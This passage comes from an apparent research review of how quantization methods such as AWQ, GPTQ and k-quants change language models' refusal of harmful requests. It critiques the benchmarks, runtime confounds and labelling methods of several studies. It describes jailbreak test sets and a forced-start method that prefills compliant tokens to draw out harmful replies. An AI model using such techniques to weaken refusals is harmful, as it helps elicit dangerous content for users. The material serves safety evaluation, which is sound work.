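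On Do-Not-Answer, Gemma's rate of harmful replies rose from 5.4% to about 8% with both AWQ and GPTQ, while the rates for Llama and Qwen hardly changed. Gemma's rate also rose to 7.7% in two 8-bit builds, although 8-bit rounding usually changes a model very little. The cause may therefore be something that all the quantized builds had in common, such as the software that ran them. If so, the comparison with the original model is misleading here, though the comparison between AWQ and GPTQ may still be fair.

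The HEx-PHI differences are small in absolute terms. The largest gap between the methods, on Llama, is six of 300 requests, or two percentage points.

GPTQ's one large loss was on SafetyBench, where its build of Llama scored 34.7%, compared with 76.5% for the original and 75.9% for AWQ. The same build still answered well on AlpacaEval, a test of general instruction following, where its win rate against a reference model fell by only one point. Since SafetyBench can't detect even the removal of the refusal direction, I wouldn't read this drop as a loss of refusal. It may come from a fault in how this build handles lettered options. Yet the drop accounts for more than half of the build's total loss in Al Hakim and colleagues' overall safety score, which averages the changes on all their safety tests.

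Their conclusion that quantization generally compromises safety also depends on the Korean and Arabic versions of MultiJail, where AWQ gave more safe replies than GPTQ in all six comparisons. Some of the decline in safe replies reflects a loss of language ability. In Arabic, Llama's safe replies fell from 31.9% to 24.7% with AWQ and 15.3% with GPTQ, but its unsafe replies also fell, from 21.4% to 11.1% with AWQ and 15.2% with GPTQ, because invalid replies replaced both. Qwen's results are more worrying because its unsafe replies in Korean rose from 10.5% to 11.4% with AWQ and 13.7% with GPTQ, and the pattern in Arabic was similar.

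### Protecting the critical weights

Al Hakim and colleagues also propose a remedy, which keeps the weights that matter most for safety and fairness at 16 bits and quantizes the rest. To find them, they estimate how sensitive a loss L is to each weight θ by averaging the squared gradient over 128 examples:

I(θ) = average of (∂L/∂θ)².

They compute this once on AdvBench, for safety, and once on Dolly, a set of ordinary instructions, for general ability. The safety score of a weight is

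S(θ) = I_safe(θ) − β·I_gen(θ),

where β sets how heavily to penalise weights that matter for everything. Without the second term, the method would mostly select weights that are important for any task. A fairness score works the same way with other data. The program adds the two scores, keeps the 60% of weights with the highest totals at 16 bits, and applies AWQ to the others.

The resulting model averages roughly 11 bits per weight, not four, because 60% of its weights are at 16 bits and 40% are at about 4.13. A fair comparison would be with an ordinary 8-bit build, which is smaller and usually stays close to the original model in the paper's own tests.

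On Llama, protection lowered harmful replies from 6.0% to 4.3% on Do-Not-Answer and from 9.0% to 7.3% on HEx-PHI. It also raised safe replies on English MultiJail from 80.6% to 90.3%. All three results are better than the original model's. On Gemma, protection undid about half of the rise in harmful replies on Do-Not-Answer, and safe replies on MultiJail fell by about one percentage point. The method also worked with GPTQ in a smaller test on Qwen, where harmful replies on HEx-PHI fell from 15.0% to 13.7%, a difference of four requests.

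The largest improvement was in Llama's safe replies in Arabic, which rose to 89.1% in the protected build, from 24.7% with plain AWQ and 31.9% in the original. Protection keeps weights at their original values, which should make a build behave more like the original, so it can't easily explain a result 57 points above the original's. Perhaps rounding the remaining 40% of weights happened to push the model towards refusal, or the protected build ran under different conditions.

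It is also unclear how much the choice of weights matters. When Al Hakim and colleagues protected 60%, 40% and 20% of Llama's weights, 4.3%, 5.1% and 4.8% of replies on Do-Not-Answer were harmful, so tripling the protected share made little difference. They also tried choosing the weights with the score from Q-resafe, another method for repairing quantized models. It did better than their own score on Do-Not-Answer at all three levels and worse on HEx-PHI at all three. A build that protected randomly chosen weights would help show whether either score beats simply using more bits.

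### A large lead for AWQ that depends on one column

von Rad, Cao and Geiger, in *UNICOMP*, compared pruning, quantization and distillation (training a smaller model to imitate a larger one). They made AWQ and GPTQ builds of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B with the same program, llm-compressor, and its default settings. The two Llama files were the same size, 5.40 GB, so unequal storage isn't a concern in this comparison.

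Their safety score averages three results, each as a percentage of the original model's result. AWQ scored 98.0 on Llama and GPTQ 84.4. On Qwen, the scores were 93.1 and 86.8. This would be the best evidence in this section for preferring AWQ, if the underlying numbers held up:

| Model | Build | Jailbreak resistance | Misuse refusal | XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Original | 86.97 | 86.97 | 57.00 |
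| Llama-3.1-8B | AWQ | 77.85 | 87.14 | 59.50 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | GPTQ | 37.00 | 88.67 | 62.00 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Original | 86.97 | 90.97 | 54.00 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | AWQ | 77.85 | 89.35 | 49.50 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | GPTQ | 59.54 | 87.90 | 51.50 |

AWQ's lead comes entirely from the jailbreak column, which covers 1,300 prompts that disguise a harmful request or wrap it in special instructions. Several scores in that column are suspiciously identical to others. Both original models scored 86.97, which is also the Llama original's misuse score. Both AWQ builds scored 77.85, which is also the misuse score of a pruned Llama, and the 59.54 for GPTQ on Qwen matches the misuse score of another pruned Llama. So many matches suggest that someone copied numbers into the wrong cells.

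The labels are also doubtful. The Longformer classifier that judged replies to these prompts matched a human's labels on 91 of 100 replies overall, but on only 8 of 13 jailbreak replies. Some of the prompts ask for an answer in Leetspeak, which replaces letters with digits, and the classifier marked a refusal written that way as harmful. It also marked some harmful replies as harmless when they had no punctuation or were in JSON.

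von Rad and colleagues advise caution about the absolute jailbreak rates, but argue that comparisons between models suffer less because every model faced the same judge. That only holds if the judge makes the same errors on every build. A build that follows the instruction to write in Leetspeak more often would also get more wrong labels, even if it refused just as often.

If we leave out the jailbreak column and average the other two results in the same way, GPTQ leads on both models, by 105.4 to 102.3 on Llama and 96.0 to 94.9 on Qwen. Most of that lead comes from XSTest, the over-refusal test, so I don't think it shows that GPTQ is safer. On misuse requests alone, GPTQ leads by 1.5 points on Llama, and AWQ leads by about the same amount on Qwen.

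The suspect values in the jailbreak column also weaken the paper's broader finding that safety is unrelated to how much ability a compressed model retains. The rank correlation between the two was −0.04 across 17 combinations of model and method, but the safety scores used to calculate it include those values.

### Four-bit AWQ and eight-bit GPTQ

Prasad and Pal ran a much larger experiment, with nine chat models from six families at six sampling temperatures (a higher temperature makes the choice of each token more random). A panel of six judge models labelled about 322,000 replies, roughly 2,000 for each of 161 combinations.

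The study compared the 16-bit originals with eight-bit GPTQ and four-bit AWQ builds. No model had both methods at the same bit width, so if a model's GPTQ build did better than its AWQ build, the extra bits could be the reason. The study is still useful for comparing AWQ with the original, and four-bit AWQ left the attack success rate unchanged or lowered it in seven of the nine models. The clearest exception was SmolLM3-3B, the least safe model before quantization, where the rate rose from 18.5% to 36.0%.

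The model in that exception is from the same family as SmolLM2-1.7B, which had by far the largest loss of refusal under NF4 in the study by Abbas and colleagues. These results cover only two models and two sets of prompts, but they fit the idea that a model's training affects its vulnerability more than the choice between common four-bit methods does.

Prasad and Pal consider sampling a bigger risk than quantization. In vulnerable models, decisions became much less stable at higher temperatures, even where the average attack success rate changed only modestly. The paper's instability measure reached 53.0% at a temperature of 1.0. The effects of quantization and temperature mostly did not compound. One reply per prompt is therefore too few to compare two methods at a temperature above zero.

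### Older audits

Two audits from 2024 gave mixed results. *Decoding Compressed Trust* (Hong and colleagues), as reported by Al Hakim and colleagues, found that quantization was generally safer than pruning and that Llama 2 models kept or even improved their fairness at four bits or more. *HarmLevelBench* (Belkhiter, Zizzo and Maffeis) tested AWQ and GPTQ on Vicuna 13B and found that quantization made the model more resistant to transfer attacks, which reuse prompts developed against another model, but less resistant to direct ones. Both audits used models that are now old. *QuantiBias* (2026) is less reassuring on fairness. It found that quantized models produced unprompted stereotypes in about a quarter of open-ended answers, although they still refused harmful requests and did not over-refuse harmless ones.

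### AWQ minus GPTQ

The table below puts the English-language four-bit comparisons on one scale. A positive number means AWQ was safer, whether the test counts safe replies, refusals or harmful replies. The first nine rows come from Al Hakim and colleagues and the other four from von Rad and colleagues.

The 95% margins are rough and were calculated from the published figures. Those for MultiJail and Do-Not-Answer are based on the variation between the three seeds, so they leave out the uncertainty from the choice of prompts. Those for HEx-PHI and misuse were calculated as if the two builds' replies were independent samples. They are probably somewhat too wide, because both builds answered the same prompts.

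| Test | Model | AWQ minus GPTQ (points) | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiJail | Gemma-7B | +0.2 | ±2.6 |
| MultiJail | Llama-3.1-8B | +1.9 | ±7.4 |
| MultiJail | Qwen2.5-7B | +0.7 | ±1.1 |
| Do-Not-Answer | Gemma-7B | +0.3 | ±2.3 |
| Do-Not-Answer | Llama-3.1-8B | +0.7 | ±1.0 |
| Do-Not-Answer | Qwen2.5-7B | −0.2 | ±0.7 |
| HEx-PHI | Gemma-7B | 0.0 | ±4.5 |
| HEx-PHI | Llama-3.1-8B | +2.0 | ±4.8 |
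| HEx-PHI | Qwen2.5-7B | +1.0 | ±5.6 |
| Misuse | Llama-3.1-8B | −1.5 | ±3.4 |
| Misuse | Qwen2.5-7B | +1.5 | ±3.3 |
| Jailbreak | Llama-3.1-8B | +40.9 | unknown, labels unreliable |
| Jailbreak | Qwen2.5-7B | +18.3 | unknown, labels unreliable |

Outside the jailbreak rows, AWQ is ahead in eight comparisons, GPTQ is ahead in two, and one is a tie. No difference exceeds its margin. AWQ may have a real advantage of about a point, which would also fit the Korean and Arabic results. But the first nine rows come from only six builds, so a single GPTQ build that turned out badly by chance would count against GPTQ in three rows.

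The ranking also varies between tests of the same model. AWQ is ahead on three of the four reliable tests for both Llama and Qwen, but it is behind on misuse for Llama and on Do-Not-Answer for Qwen. Some of the margins of error are wide enough to hide a difference of several points, especially for Llama on MultiJail, but they are too narrow to hide a difference of tens of points on direct English requests to these builds.

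## The largest reported gap, and the effects of runtime and labelling

Kadadekar reports far larger differences than these audits. Refusal typically fell by 12 to 68 points in his AWQ and GPTQ builds, while it changed by no more than 3 points in any Q4_K_M build of the same models. At face value, this gap is the best evidence that the quantization method matters at about four bits, but the AWQ and GPTQ builds ran in a different program from the k-quants, and the two figures come from different ways of labelling replies.

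### Six models in 51 versions

Kadadekar tested Llama-3.2-1B and 3B, Qwen2.5-1.5B and 7B, Phi-2 and Mistral-7B. Each model came in six or seven GGUF versions, from 16 or 8 bits down to Q2_K. He made GPTQ builds of all six and AWQ builds of all but Phi-2, whose architecture didn't work with the AWQ software. Banterhearts' *Technical Report 142 v3* (2026), a longer account of the same data from Kadadekar's own research project, gives a group size of 128 for both GPTQ and AWQ.

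Every version answered 468 safety prompts and 735 ordinary prompts, which included summaries, questions and programming tasks. The refusal rates cover 220 of the safety prompts. AdvBench supplied 100 of them, and the other 120 consist of 30 harmful requests, each written once directly and three times in disguise, for instance as role play.

Kadadekar measured quality mainly by BERTScore, which compares the meaning of a reply with that of a reference answer. He classed a build as a "hidden danger" if its BERTScore fell by no more than two points while its refusal rate fell by at least ten. Seven of the 11 AWQ and GPTQ builds met this definition, as did two k-quants at two and three bits. The table gives the change in refusal rate, measured by keyword matching, in percentage points. The AWQ and GPTQ figures for Qwen2.5-7B follow from the averages Banterhearts reports for each method.

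| Model | Q4_K_M | AWQ | GPTQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | −3.2 | −61.8 | −68.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −10.0 | −22.7 | −20.9 |
| Phi-2 | −3.6 | no build | −55.5 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | −4.1 | −24.5 | −47.7 |
| Mistral-7B | −1.4 | −15.9 | −12.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +1.4 | −14.1 | −18.6 |

Refusal fell in all 11 builds. The four Qwen builds were not labelled a "hidden danger" only because their quality fell too, so an ordinary quality check would probably have caught them. By contrast, Llama-3.2-1B's BERTScore rose by more than eight points under both methods.

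Kadadekar's main conclusion is that good quality scores don't justify skipping direct safety tests, because the relation between quality and safety isn't stable. For each of 36 pairings of a quality measure with a safety measure, the correlation was positive in some models and negative in others. He doesn't claim that quality and safety are never correlated, and he limits his findings to the models and builds he tested. The Banterhearts report goes further and calls AWQ and GPTQ "categorically more dangerous" than Q4_K_M, a claim about the methods themselves that needs stronger evidence.

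### The second judge and the internal probes

Kadadekar checked his main judge, Gemma 3 12B, by having a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4, relabel 11,470 replies. The two agreed on 89.9% of them, including 91.1% on AdvBench and 86.1% on the jailbreak set. When they disagreed, Sonnet was mostly stricter about replies that gave harmful content after a disclaimer. Kadadekar reports that none of his ten worst cases (nine hidden dangers and one near miss) changed category. No human labelled the replies, but a quirk of one judge is unlikely to explain losses this large.

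He also looked for signs of the damage inside the models, using the originals and the AWQ and GPTQ builds. The refusal direction hardly moved, and its cosine with the original direction stayed above 0.97 in every build, including those that had lost most of their refusals. Changes in first-token uncertainty and in the model's confidence didn't separate dangerous builds from the rest either. Neurons that responded very differently to harmful and harmless prompts had 1.39 times as much rounding error as other neurons. This difference was highly significant, but about as large in builds that kept their refusals as in those that didn't. Kadadekar therefore calls these probes weak and doesn't claim to have found a mechanism.

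The wording of refusals was a better guide. Builds that refused less often also used a wider variety of opening phrases and wrote longer refusals. Kadadekar combined four such features into an index,

RTSI = Σ wᵢφᵢ,

where φᵢ is the size of the change in feature i, scaled to run from 0 to 1 across the study, and wᵢ is larger for features that tracked the loss of refusal more closely. A cutoff of 0.10 sent all ten of the worst cases for further testing and put 23 of the 45 non-baseline versions in a low-risk group. The change in the refusal rate alone caught eight of the ten. The index is less useful than it sounds, since computing it requires replies to harmful prompts, and anyone who has those can simply label them. It also put all 11 AWQ and GPTQ builds above the cutoff, which is what one would expect if a change of runtime had altered the wording.

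### Keyword matching and judge labels

The measured loss of refusal in the Q2_K build of Llama-3.2-1B depends heavily on the labelling method. By keyword matching, the refusal rate on harmful requests fell from about 94% in the original model to 37% in the Q2_K build, a drop of about 57 points. According to the judge, it fell only from about 100% to 98%.

Keyword matching and the judge can disagree when a reply contains neither a familiar refusal phrase nor any harmful help. Keyword matching counts such a reply as a failure to refuse. The judge had only two labels, refusal and compliance, and may have counted incoherent or evasive text as refusal. The build's BERTScore fell by almost ten points, so many of its replies were probably poor. If so, neither figure measures how often the model recognised a harmful request and declined it.

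Unusual wording causes the same disagreement in models that work well. Mistral-7B often opened its refusals with phrases like "I must clarify that I", which the keyword list didn't contain. Across its GGUF builds, keyword matching found refusals in 12% to 29% of replies, while the judge found them in 83% to 93%. The keyword-measured drops in Mistral's refusal rate under AWQ and GPTQ therefore come from a method that already missed about three quarters of its refusals.

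This also affects the headline comparison. The losses of 12 to 68 points are keyword figures, but the limit of 3 points for Q4_K_M comes from the judge. By keyword matching, the Q4_K_M build of Llama-3.2-3B lost ten points. The table gives both measurements for the models where Banterhearts lists them:

| Model | Build | Keyword shift | Judge shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | Q4_K_M | −3.2 | −0.5 |
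| Llama-3.2-1B | AWQ | −61.8 | −37.4 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | GPTQ | −68.2 | −44.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Q4_K_M | −10.0 | 0.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | AWQ | −22.7 | −22.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | GPTQ | −20.9 | −21.8 |
| Phi-2 | Q4_K_M | −3.6 | +2.7 |
| Phi-2 | GPTQ | −55.5 | −28.1 |

On the judge's labels, the gap between Q4_K_M and the other two methods shrinks to 37 and 44 points for Llama-3.2-1B but remains very large. With about 220 replies per build, the 95% margin on those differences is roughly seven points, so chance doesn't explain them. For Llama-3.2-3B the gap is 22 or 23 points. The losses reported for the k-quants among the ten worst cases are less well supported. On the judge's labels, they were 3.6, 3.6 and 8.4 points, all below Kadadekar's threshold of ten.

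Keyword matching doesn't always exaggerate the loss of refusal. The paper reports maximum judge-based shifts of 56.8 points for AWQ and 51.4 for GPTQ, both larger than the figures for Llama-3.2-1B. Banterhearts attributes these maximum shifts to Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B, so Mistral may have lost much more refusal than its keyword figures indicate.

### The missing baseline

Kadadekar ran the baselines and the GGUF versions in Ollama, which uses llama.cpp, and the AWQ and GPTQ versions in Transformers. For the two largest models, he used the 8-bit Q8_0 version as the baseline because Ollama offered no 16-bit one.

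He gives no refusal rate for any original in Transformers. He did load the originals there for the internal probes, but the probes measured activations and next-token probabilities, not refusals. If R is the refusal rate, the reported shift for an AWQ build is therefore

R(AWQ, Transformers) − R(original, Ollama)
= [R(AWQ, Transformers) − R(original, Transformers)]
+ [R(original, Transformers) − R(original, Ollama)].

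The first bracket is the effect of quantization, and the second is the effect of changing the runtime. The study measured only their sum. For Q4_K_M the second bracket is zero, because both versions ran in Ollama.

The Banterhearts report acknowledges that the runtime may explain part of the difference, but Kadadekar leaves this out of the limitations in his paper. According to the report, every build ran at temperature zero with the model's own chat template, but two programs can still turn the same request into different tokens. *Friends Don't Let Friends Use Ollama*, a critical blog post, explains that Ollama has its own configuration file for the chat template, system prompt and stop tokens, even though a GGUF file can already contain a template. Transformers reads its template from the original model's files. Kadadekar doesn't report comparing the tokens, though this would be easy to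 do.

The quality scores suggest that something besides rounding changed. ROUGE-L measures the longest sequence of words that a reply shares, in order, with a reference answer. For Llama-3.2-1B, it rose by 25.8 points with AWQ and 27.3 with GPTQ. Rounding error moves a model away from its original, and there is no obvious reason why that should bring its summaries and answers so much closer to the references. The two methods also round differently, yet they changed the scores by almost the same amount. Llama-3.2-1B's coherence rose by 17.9 points with AWQ and 18.3 with GPTQ, and its BERTScore rose by 8.3 and 8.5. Qwen2.5-1.5B's BERTScore fell by 13.7 and 13.0 points.

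These matching changes may have a shared cause, and the runtime is an obvious candidate. For instance, a different template or stopping rule could make replies shorter or more direct, and so closer to a short reference. Both methods also used four-bit codes in groups of 128, which might damage a given model in similar ways, but such damage is unlikely to explain a matching improvement of 26 points.

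A formatting error can look like damage from quantization. Patodiya (2026), in *Broken on Arrival*, tested two GGUF builds of DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B that had no chat template, so Ollama used a generic one. The builds solved 16 and 18 of 164 programming tasks with the generic template, but the same files solved 98 and 101 with the model's documented template.

### Unquantized models in other runtimes

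Kadadekar had already compared runtimes in March 2026, three months before the paper. In Banterhearts' *Technical Report 136* (2026), three of the six models ran as Q4_K_M and Q8_0 builds in Ollama and as unquantized 16-bit models in vLLM and TGI, two programs for serving models to many users. The prompts were the same AdvBench and jailbreak sets. The table gives refusal rates by keyword matching, in per cent:

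| Model and prompts | Ollama, Q4_K_M | Ollama, Q8_0 | vLLM, 16-bit | TGI, 16-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, AdvBench | 88.0 | 95.0 | 54.0 | 54.0 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, jailbreak set | 92.5 | 98.3 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, AdvBench | 54.0 | 49.0 | 69.0 | 69.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, jailbreak set | 89.2 | 94.2 | 58.3 | 57.5 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, AdvBench | 98.0 | 99.0 | 98.0 | 98.0 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, jailbreak set | 63.3 | 71.7 | 57.5 | 45.8 |

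The unquantized Llama-3.2-1B refused far less often in vLLM and TGI than its four-bit build did in Ollama. Quantization can't be the cause, because the version that refused less was unquantized. General knowledge barely changed, with the model scoring 36.0% on MMLU as Q8_0 in Ollama and 32.5% in vLLM.

Pooling the two sets of prompts gives the same 220 requests as in the later study. Moving from Q8_0 in Ollama to 16 bits in vLLM lowered refusal by 45 points for Llama-3.2-1B, compared with losses of 62 points for AWQ and 68 for GPTQ in the later study. For Llama-3.2-3B, the drop was 10 points, about half of the later study's losses. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, it was 8 points in vLLM and 15 in TGI, compared with 25 for AWQ and 48 for GPTQ in the later study.

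If Transformers behaves like vLLM, the runtime explains most of the apparent damage to Llama-3.2-1B, roughly half of the damage to Llama-3.2-3B, and less of the damage to Qwen2.5-1.5B. This is an inference because Kadadekar didn't test Transformers in this comparison, although all three programs normally use the same Hugging Face files for the weights and the template. The drops were also measured by keyword matching, which agreed with a judge on about 86% of the replies from Q8_0 builds but only about 67% of those from vLLM, so part of the drop may be a change in wording.

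The AdvBench result for Llama-3.2-3B is probably such a change. The model's refusal rate by keyword matching was 49% in Ollama and 69% in vLLM, but in the later study the judge classified all of its Ollama responses as refusals. The keyword list presumably just matched more of its refusals in vLLM.

Kadadekar suspects the chat template is the cause. Replies from Ollama shared only 20% to 28% of their words with replies from vLLM and TGI, while the two Ollama builds shared 67% with each other, and vLLM and TGI shared 74%. Such a large difference in the text is consistent with a changed prompt, but the Banterhearts report calls this explanation supported but not proven. Nobody has run the decisive test of sending identical tokens to both programs.

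Small numerical differences between the programs are a less likely cause. *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* examined how the number of prompts vLLM processes together affects refusal. Standard vLLM reproduced 22 of 55 suspected label changes, and none recurred under a setting that removes the effect of batching. A separate test that varied which prompts shared a batch found no overall effect, though it could not have detected one smaller than about 4.7 points. Batching seems to change some individual labels without causing a drop as large as 45 points.

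*Edge LLM Inference Under Real-World Constraints* lists Kadadekar's technical reports. The March comparison is the only one listed that compares runtimes for safety, so no later test of his settles the question.

### Other evidence on the same models

A comparison by Abbas and colleagues also makes me doubt that four-bit rounding caused most of the loss in Llama-3.2-1B. They loaded the 16-bit model and its NF4 build through Transformers, and refusal on AdvBench was only 0.4 points lower with NF4. NF4 rounds differently from AWQ and GPTQ, and AdvBench contains no disguised requests, so the results could both be correct. Still, I would be surprised if one kind of four-bit rounding barely changed how often this model refuses while two others removed more than half of its refusals.

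Qwen2.5-7B gives a closer comparison, because Al Hakim and colleagues tested it with both AWQ and GPTQ. Its rate of safe replies to direct English requests changed by less than one point under either method. In Kadadekar's study, the keyword losses for that model were 14 and 19 points.

Qwen2.5-1.5B gives the strongest evidence of real damage from quantization. Changing the runtime lowered its refusal rate by 8 to 15 points in the March test, much less than the 48 points it later lost with GPTQ. Its quality also fell sharply with GPTQ, so that build may have been poor. But keyword matching fails most often on heavily damaged replies. It showed a 50-point drop in refusals for the model's Q2_K build, yet the judge still counted 83% of that build's replies as refusals.

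### Unequal bits and small samples

The Q4_K_M build also used over half a bit more per weight than the AWQ and GPTQ builds, because those used groups of 128.

The extra storage can't explain much of the gap, because k-quants with fewer bits than the AWQ and GPTQ builds also did better. On the judge's labels, Q3_K_S, which uses about 3.5 bits per weight, didn't change Llama-3.2-3B's refusal rate and lowered Mistral-7B's by only 1.4 points. Banterhearts takes such results as evidence that the method matters as much as the precision. But the runtime could also have produced them, since every k-quant ran in Ollama.

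Sample size matters more for the smaller differences. The Banterhearts runtime report estimates the smallest difference its tests would detect four times out of five. This is 16 to 18 points for the 120 jailbreak prompts and, depending on how often the model refuses, 5 to 19 points for the 100 AdvBench prompts. By the same calculation, pooling the two sets lowers the limit to roughly 8 to 13 points. A loss of 60 points is far above this, but Mistral's loss of 12 points with GPTQ is close to it. The study couldn't reliably detect a true loss of five points in a Q4_K_M build unless the original refused nearly every request.

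Comparing AWQ with GPTQ is safer because both ran in Transformers. By keyword matching, AWQ kept more refusals than GPTQ on Llama-3.2-1B (by 6 points), Qwen2.5-1.5B (23) and Qwen2.5-7B (5), while GPTQ kept more on Llama-3.2-3B (2) and Mistral-7B (4). Only the gap on Qwen2.5-1.5B is clearly larger than the detection limit, and both builds of that model lost more than 12 points of BERTScore. On the judge's labels, AWQ was 7 points ahead on Llama-3.2-1B and GPTQ was 1 point ahead on Llama-3.2-3B. These results agree with the audits in the previous section, where AWQ was slightly ahead on average but not consistently.

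### Files that don't work

A refusal test is also informative only if the build can still answer questions. Patodiya checked this for 305 GGUF files in Ollama's official library, using 15 easy programming tasks to find possible failures and then 164 tasks to confirm them. Seven files solved six or fewer of the 164 tasks. All seven were two- or three-bit k-quants of models with at most four billion parameters. They included Llama-3.2-1B's q2_K file, which solved none, and its q3_K_S file, which solved six.

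These are probably the files behind two of Kadadekar's results, because his March comparison used builds from the same library with the same naming scheme. If they are, the Q2_K build that refused 37% or 98% of harmful requests, depending on the scoring method, could barely do other tasks either. Patodiya notes that non-functional builds still write text at normal speed and don't crash or refuse. When asked for a short function, one wrote a fluent introduction, the function's first line and a description, but no working code. A similarly empty reply to a harmful request would contain neither a refusal phrase nor anything harmful, which would explain why the keyword list and the judge disagreed so strongly.

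Patodiya rebuilt five of the seven files from the original weights, without an importance matrix, and every rounded weight matched, so the usual procedure, not file corruption, had produced the broken models. For Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, adding an importance matrix raised the Q2_K build from zero to between 106 and 113 solved tasks. It raised two of the three Q3_K builds from zero to between 76 and 89, while the third stayed at 30 or below. The 1.5B version of that model still worked when built without an importance matrix, so neither the format nor the size predicts the failure. Patodiya didn't rebuild the two Llama files, and Unsloth's calibrated builds of the same Llama model also failed most of the tasks.

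None of the seven was a four-bit file, so this doesn't explain the good results for Q4_K_M, but it does make Llama-3.2-1B a poor guide to how refusal changes at two and three bits. The audit didn't cover the AWQ and GPTQ builds, which Kadadekar made himself with AutoAWQ and AutoGPTQ. His two builds of Qwen2.5-1.5B lost nearly as much BERTScore as the Q2_K build of the same model (13 to 14 points), which is a warning sign. Patodiya's test takes about 30 seconds per file, so it seems sensible to run something like it before counting refusals.

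### Testing every format in one program

Transformers can now run all the versions needed to separate the two brackets. Hugging Face's *GGUF* page describes the older way of loading a GGUF file, which unpacks its weights to 32 bits. The unpacked model keeps its k-quant rounding errors but takes about 30 GB of memory for 7.6 billion parameters. *GGUF kernels*, a newer package on Hugging Face, contains llama.cpp routines that compute directly with the packed weights in PyTorch, which Transformers runs on, so a Q4_K_M build no longer needs a full-size copy in memory.

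A researcher could therefore load the original, Q4_K_M, AWQ and GPTQ versions of Llama-3.2-1B in Transformers and give them the same tokens. Running the original in Ollama as well would measure the effect of the runtime. At 220 prompts each, the five runs would produce 1,100 replies. Kadadekar's safety tests produced 48,603 replies in about 35 GPU-hours, so at that rate the experiment would take less than an hour. Kaya has since used matched builds of other models to isolate the rounding error.

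Testing in one program wouldn't show exactly what users experience, because most people run GGUF files in llama.cpp or Ollama with whatever template those programs supply. A developer who wants to know whether a particular product refuses would need to test that product's own setup. For comparing quantization methods, though, the most important measurement is the original model's refusal rate in Transformers. If it refuses about half of the 220 requests by keyword matching, as it did in vLLM, then most of the largest reported gap comes from the runtime. If it refuses about 94%, as it did in Ollama, then AWQ and GPTQ did damage this model.

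## A controlled comparison: same model, same bits, different rounding error

Kaya comes closest to a fair comparison of methods at equal bit width because he measured every build against an original in the same runtime. Kadadekar did not do this for AWQ and GPTQ. Kaya also asked whether a build's shift comes from its particular rounding error or would follow from any weight change of the same size, a question the audits leave open.

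### Three models and two ways to start a reply

Kaya tested Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507. His standard four-bit build used the mlx-lm default, which applies affine round-to-nearest quantization to groups of 64 weights and takes 4.50 bits per weight.

In the setting Kaya calls the free start, the model receives a prompt and begins the reply itself. The prompts are 400 harmful requests from WildJailbreak, which disguises them with tactics real users have tried. In the forced start, the model receives one of 562 plain harmful requests and the first eight tokens of a compliant reply, which it then continues. Kaya chose the forced start for his primary test because refusal is weakest there, which should make any erosion easiest to detect. It isn't a realistic attack on a local model, because anyone who holds the weights can remove the safety training outright.

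This comparison measures compliance. A judge model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, is given the request and the whole reply, and labels the reply as complying, partly complying, not complying or incoherent. The first two labels count as compliance, so a positive shift means that a build complied more often than its original. Searching for refusal phrases wouldn't work in the forced start, because the supplied tokens take up the part of the reply where such phrases normally appear.

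All the main tests used greedy decoding and capped each reply at 128 tokens. When Kaya regenerated 100 forced-start replies from the same 16-bit weights, the text was identical every time for both models he checked, so the runtime added no randomness. In the forced start, his 8-bit baseline builds changed up to about a tenth of the labels but shifted no rate by more than 1.2 points. The default four-bit builds changed 18.0%, 18.5% and 8.0% of the labels. Kaya fixed the main tests before collecting their data, but he kept the plan in a private repository rather than a public registry.

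### Two shifts with opposite signs

The table gives the shift in compliance for the default four-bit build of each model, in percentage points:

| Model | Forced start, judge | Forced start, human labels | Free start, judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | +6.2 | +19.4 | −2.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.0 | +0.7 | −10.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | −1.6 | −4.0 | +3.8 |

In the forced start, Qwen2.5-3B's compliance rose from 18.0% to 24.2%. The four-bit build complied with 68 requests that the original had not, and the reverse happened on 33. The rise was 11.0 points under a second judge, Llama Guard 3, which labels replies as safe or unsafe. Compliance did not change significantly in either of the other models.

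For the human labels, Kaya read 400 pairs of replies without knowing which build had produced each reply. He read every pair in which the judge had labeled only one reply harmful, plus 25 random pairs per model in which it had labeled both harmful and 25 in which it had labeled neither harmful. Among the Qwen2.5-3B pairs that the judge had split, he found only the four-bit reply harmful in 34 and only the original model's reply harmful in 9, which is good evidence that the shift was toward harmful replies.

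The size of the difference is much less certain. The 25 pairs from the "neither" group represent 393 requests, so one differing pair among them moves the estimate by 2.8 points (393/25/562). The split pairs contribute only 4.4 of the 19.4 points ((34 − 9)/562). The rest comes from the 50 randomly chosen pairs, which is why the 95% interval is wide, from 6.0 to 33.4 points.

Much of the disagreement between Kaya and the judge concerns replies that the cap cut off, many of which opened with something like a refusal and then began to comply. The judge tended to count only harmful content already in the text, while Kaya counted a reply that had clearly begun to deliver it. Truncation doesn't seem to produce the shift. On 150 requests, the shift measured with the judge was +4.0 points with the normal cap and +6.0 with a cap three times as long. A second human reader would still help, since Kaya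 is the only one and no other test in the study has human labels.

In the free start, Llama-3.2-3B's compliance fell from 45.0% to 34.8%. The build stopped complying with 54 of the 400 prompts and began complying with 13. If changes in either direction were equally likely, a split this uneven would occur less than once in a million tries. The 8-bit build's compliance fell by only 1.3 points. Compliance also fell by 7.2 points when scored by Llama Guard, and by 5.0 points when scored by the main judge on SORRY-Bench, another set of harmful requests.

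These 400 prompts followed an earlier set of 200, on which Llama's shift was −14.5 points and Qwen3-4B's was +10.0, with an interval of 5 to 15. On the new prompts, Qwen3-4B's shift was only 3.8 points and was no longer significant after correction for multiple tests. An audit that stopped at the first 200 prompts would have reported a ten-point loss of refusal for Qwen3-4B, when the real figure is probably less than half that.

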